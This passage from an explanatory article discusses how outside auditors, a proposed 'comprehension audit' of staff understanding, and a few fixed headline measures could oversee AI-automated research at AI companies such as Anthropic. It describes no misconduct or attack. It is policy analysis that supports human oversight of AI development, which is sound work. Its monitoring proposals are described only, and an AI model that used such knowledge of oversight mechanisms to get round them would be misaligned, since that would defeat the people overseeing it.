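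### Outside auditors and a few fixed measures

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its internal risk assessment teams have, and wants them to monitor measures like those it published. Outside monitoring would help with both secrecy and selective reporting. An auditor could check whether one week in July was typical, choose the samples used to measure defect rates, and confirm that a public summary matches the confidential figures without revealing them. METR has already shown the value of this by comparing Anthropic's private estimate of its pace with the public phrase "less than two". But auditors depend on access that the company can withdraw. Anthropic cancelled METR's planned check of how it splits compute between capabilities and safety, one of the measures a dashboard needs most.

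Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit" to test people's understanding directly. Auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a new training method, and interview the people responsible for it for up to 90 minutes at short notice. Without using AI to produce their answers, the researchers would have to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their choices. They wouldn't have to explain why the trained model acts as it does, since nobody in the field can fully explain that. If they failed, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depended on the work until it had fixed the problem.

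Auditors would need only a modest sample. If staff fail to understand 10% of the company's research projects, 22 randomly chosen audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, because the chance that all 22 pass is 0.9^22, or about 10%. If the failure rate is 25%, nine audits are enough. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a 22-audit trial would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the work of giving the auditors access. That is a small expense for a company whose median researcher uses hundreds of dollars of AI a day.

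A failed audit has a clear consequence, which no measure on Chan and colleagues' list does. But nobody has tried such an audit at an AI company, and auditors would still have to judge how much understanding is enough. Audits can't replace the dashboard, because they don't show how fast research is moving or where the compute is going. Bodkin and colleagues see the two as complementary, since a sudden fall in review time could show auditors where to look.

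Committing to a few headline measures in advance would shorten the dashboard and make it harder for a company to drop a measure when its results worsen. A reasonable set would be compute efficiency, the share of research tasks that AI leads, the distribution of compute, and defects by level of review. Companies would publish all four each quarter and recalculate the old figures whenever they changed a definition. The other ten measures could go to auditors and governments. Alder and Birch would look very different on defects but alike on the other three headline measures.

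Chan and colleagues expect any list of measures to change as people learn more about automation. If staff stopped reviewing AI-written code altogether, companies could no longer compare defects in reviewed and unreviewed work, and would need another way to find out whether anyone understood the code.
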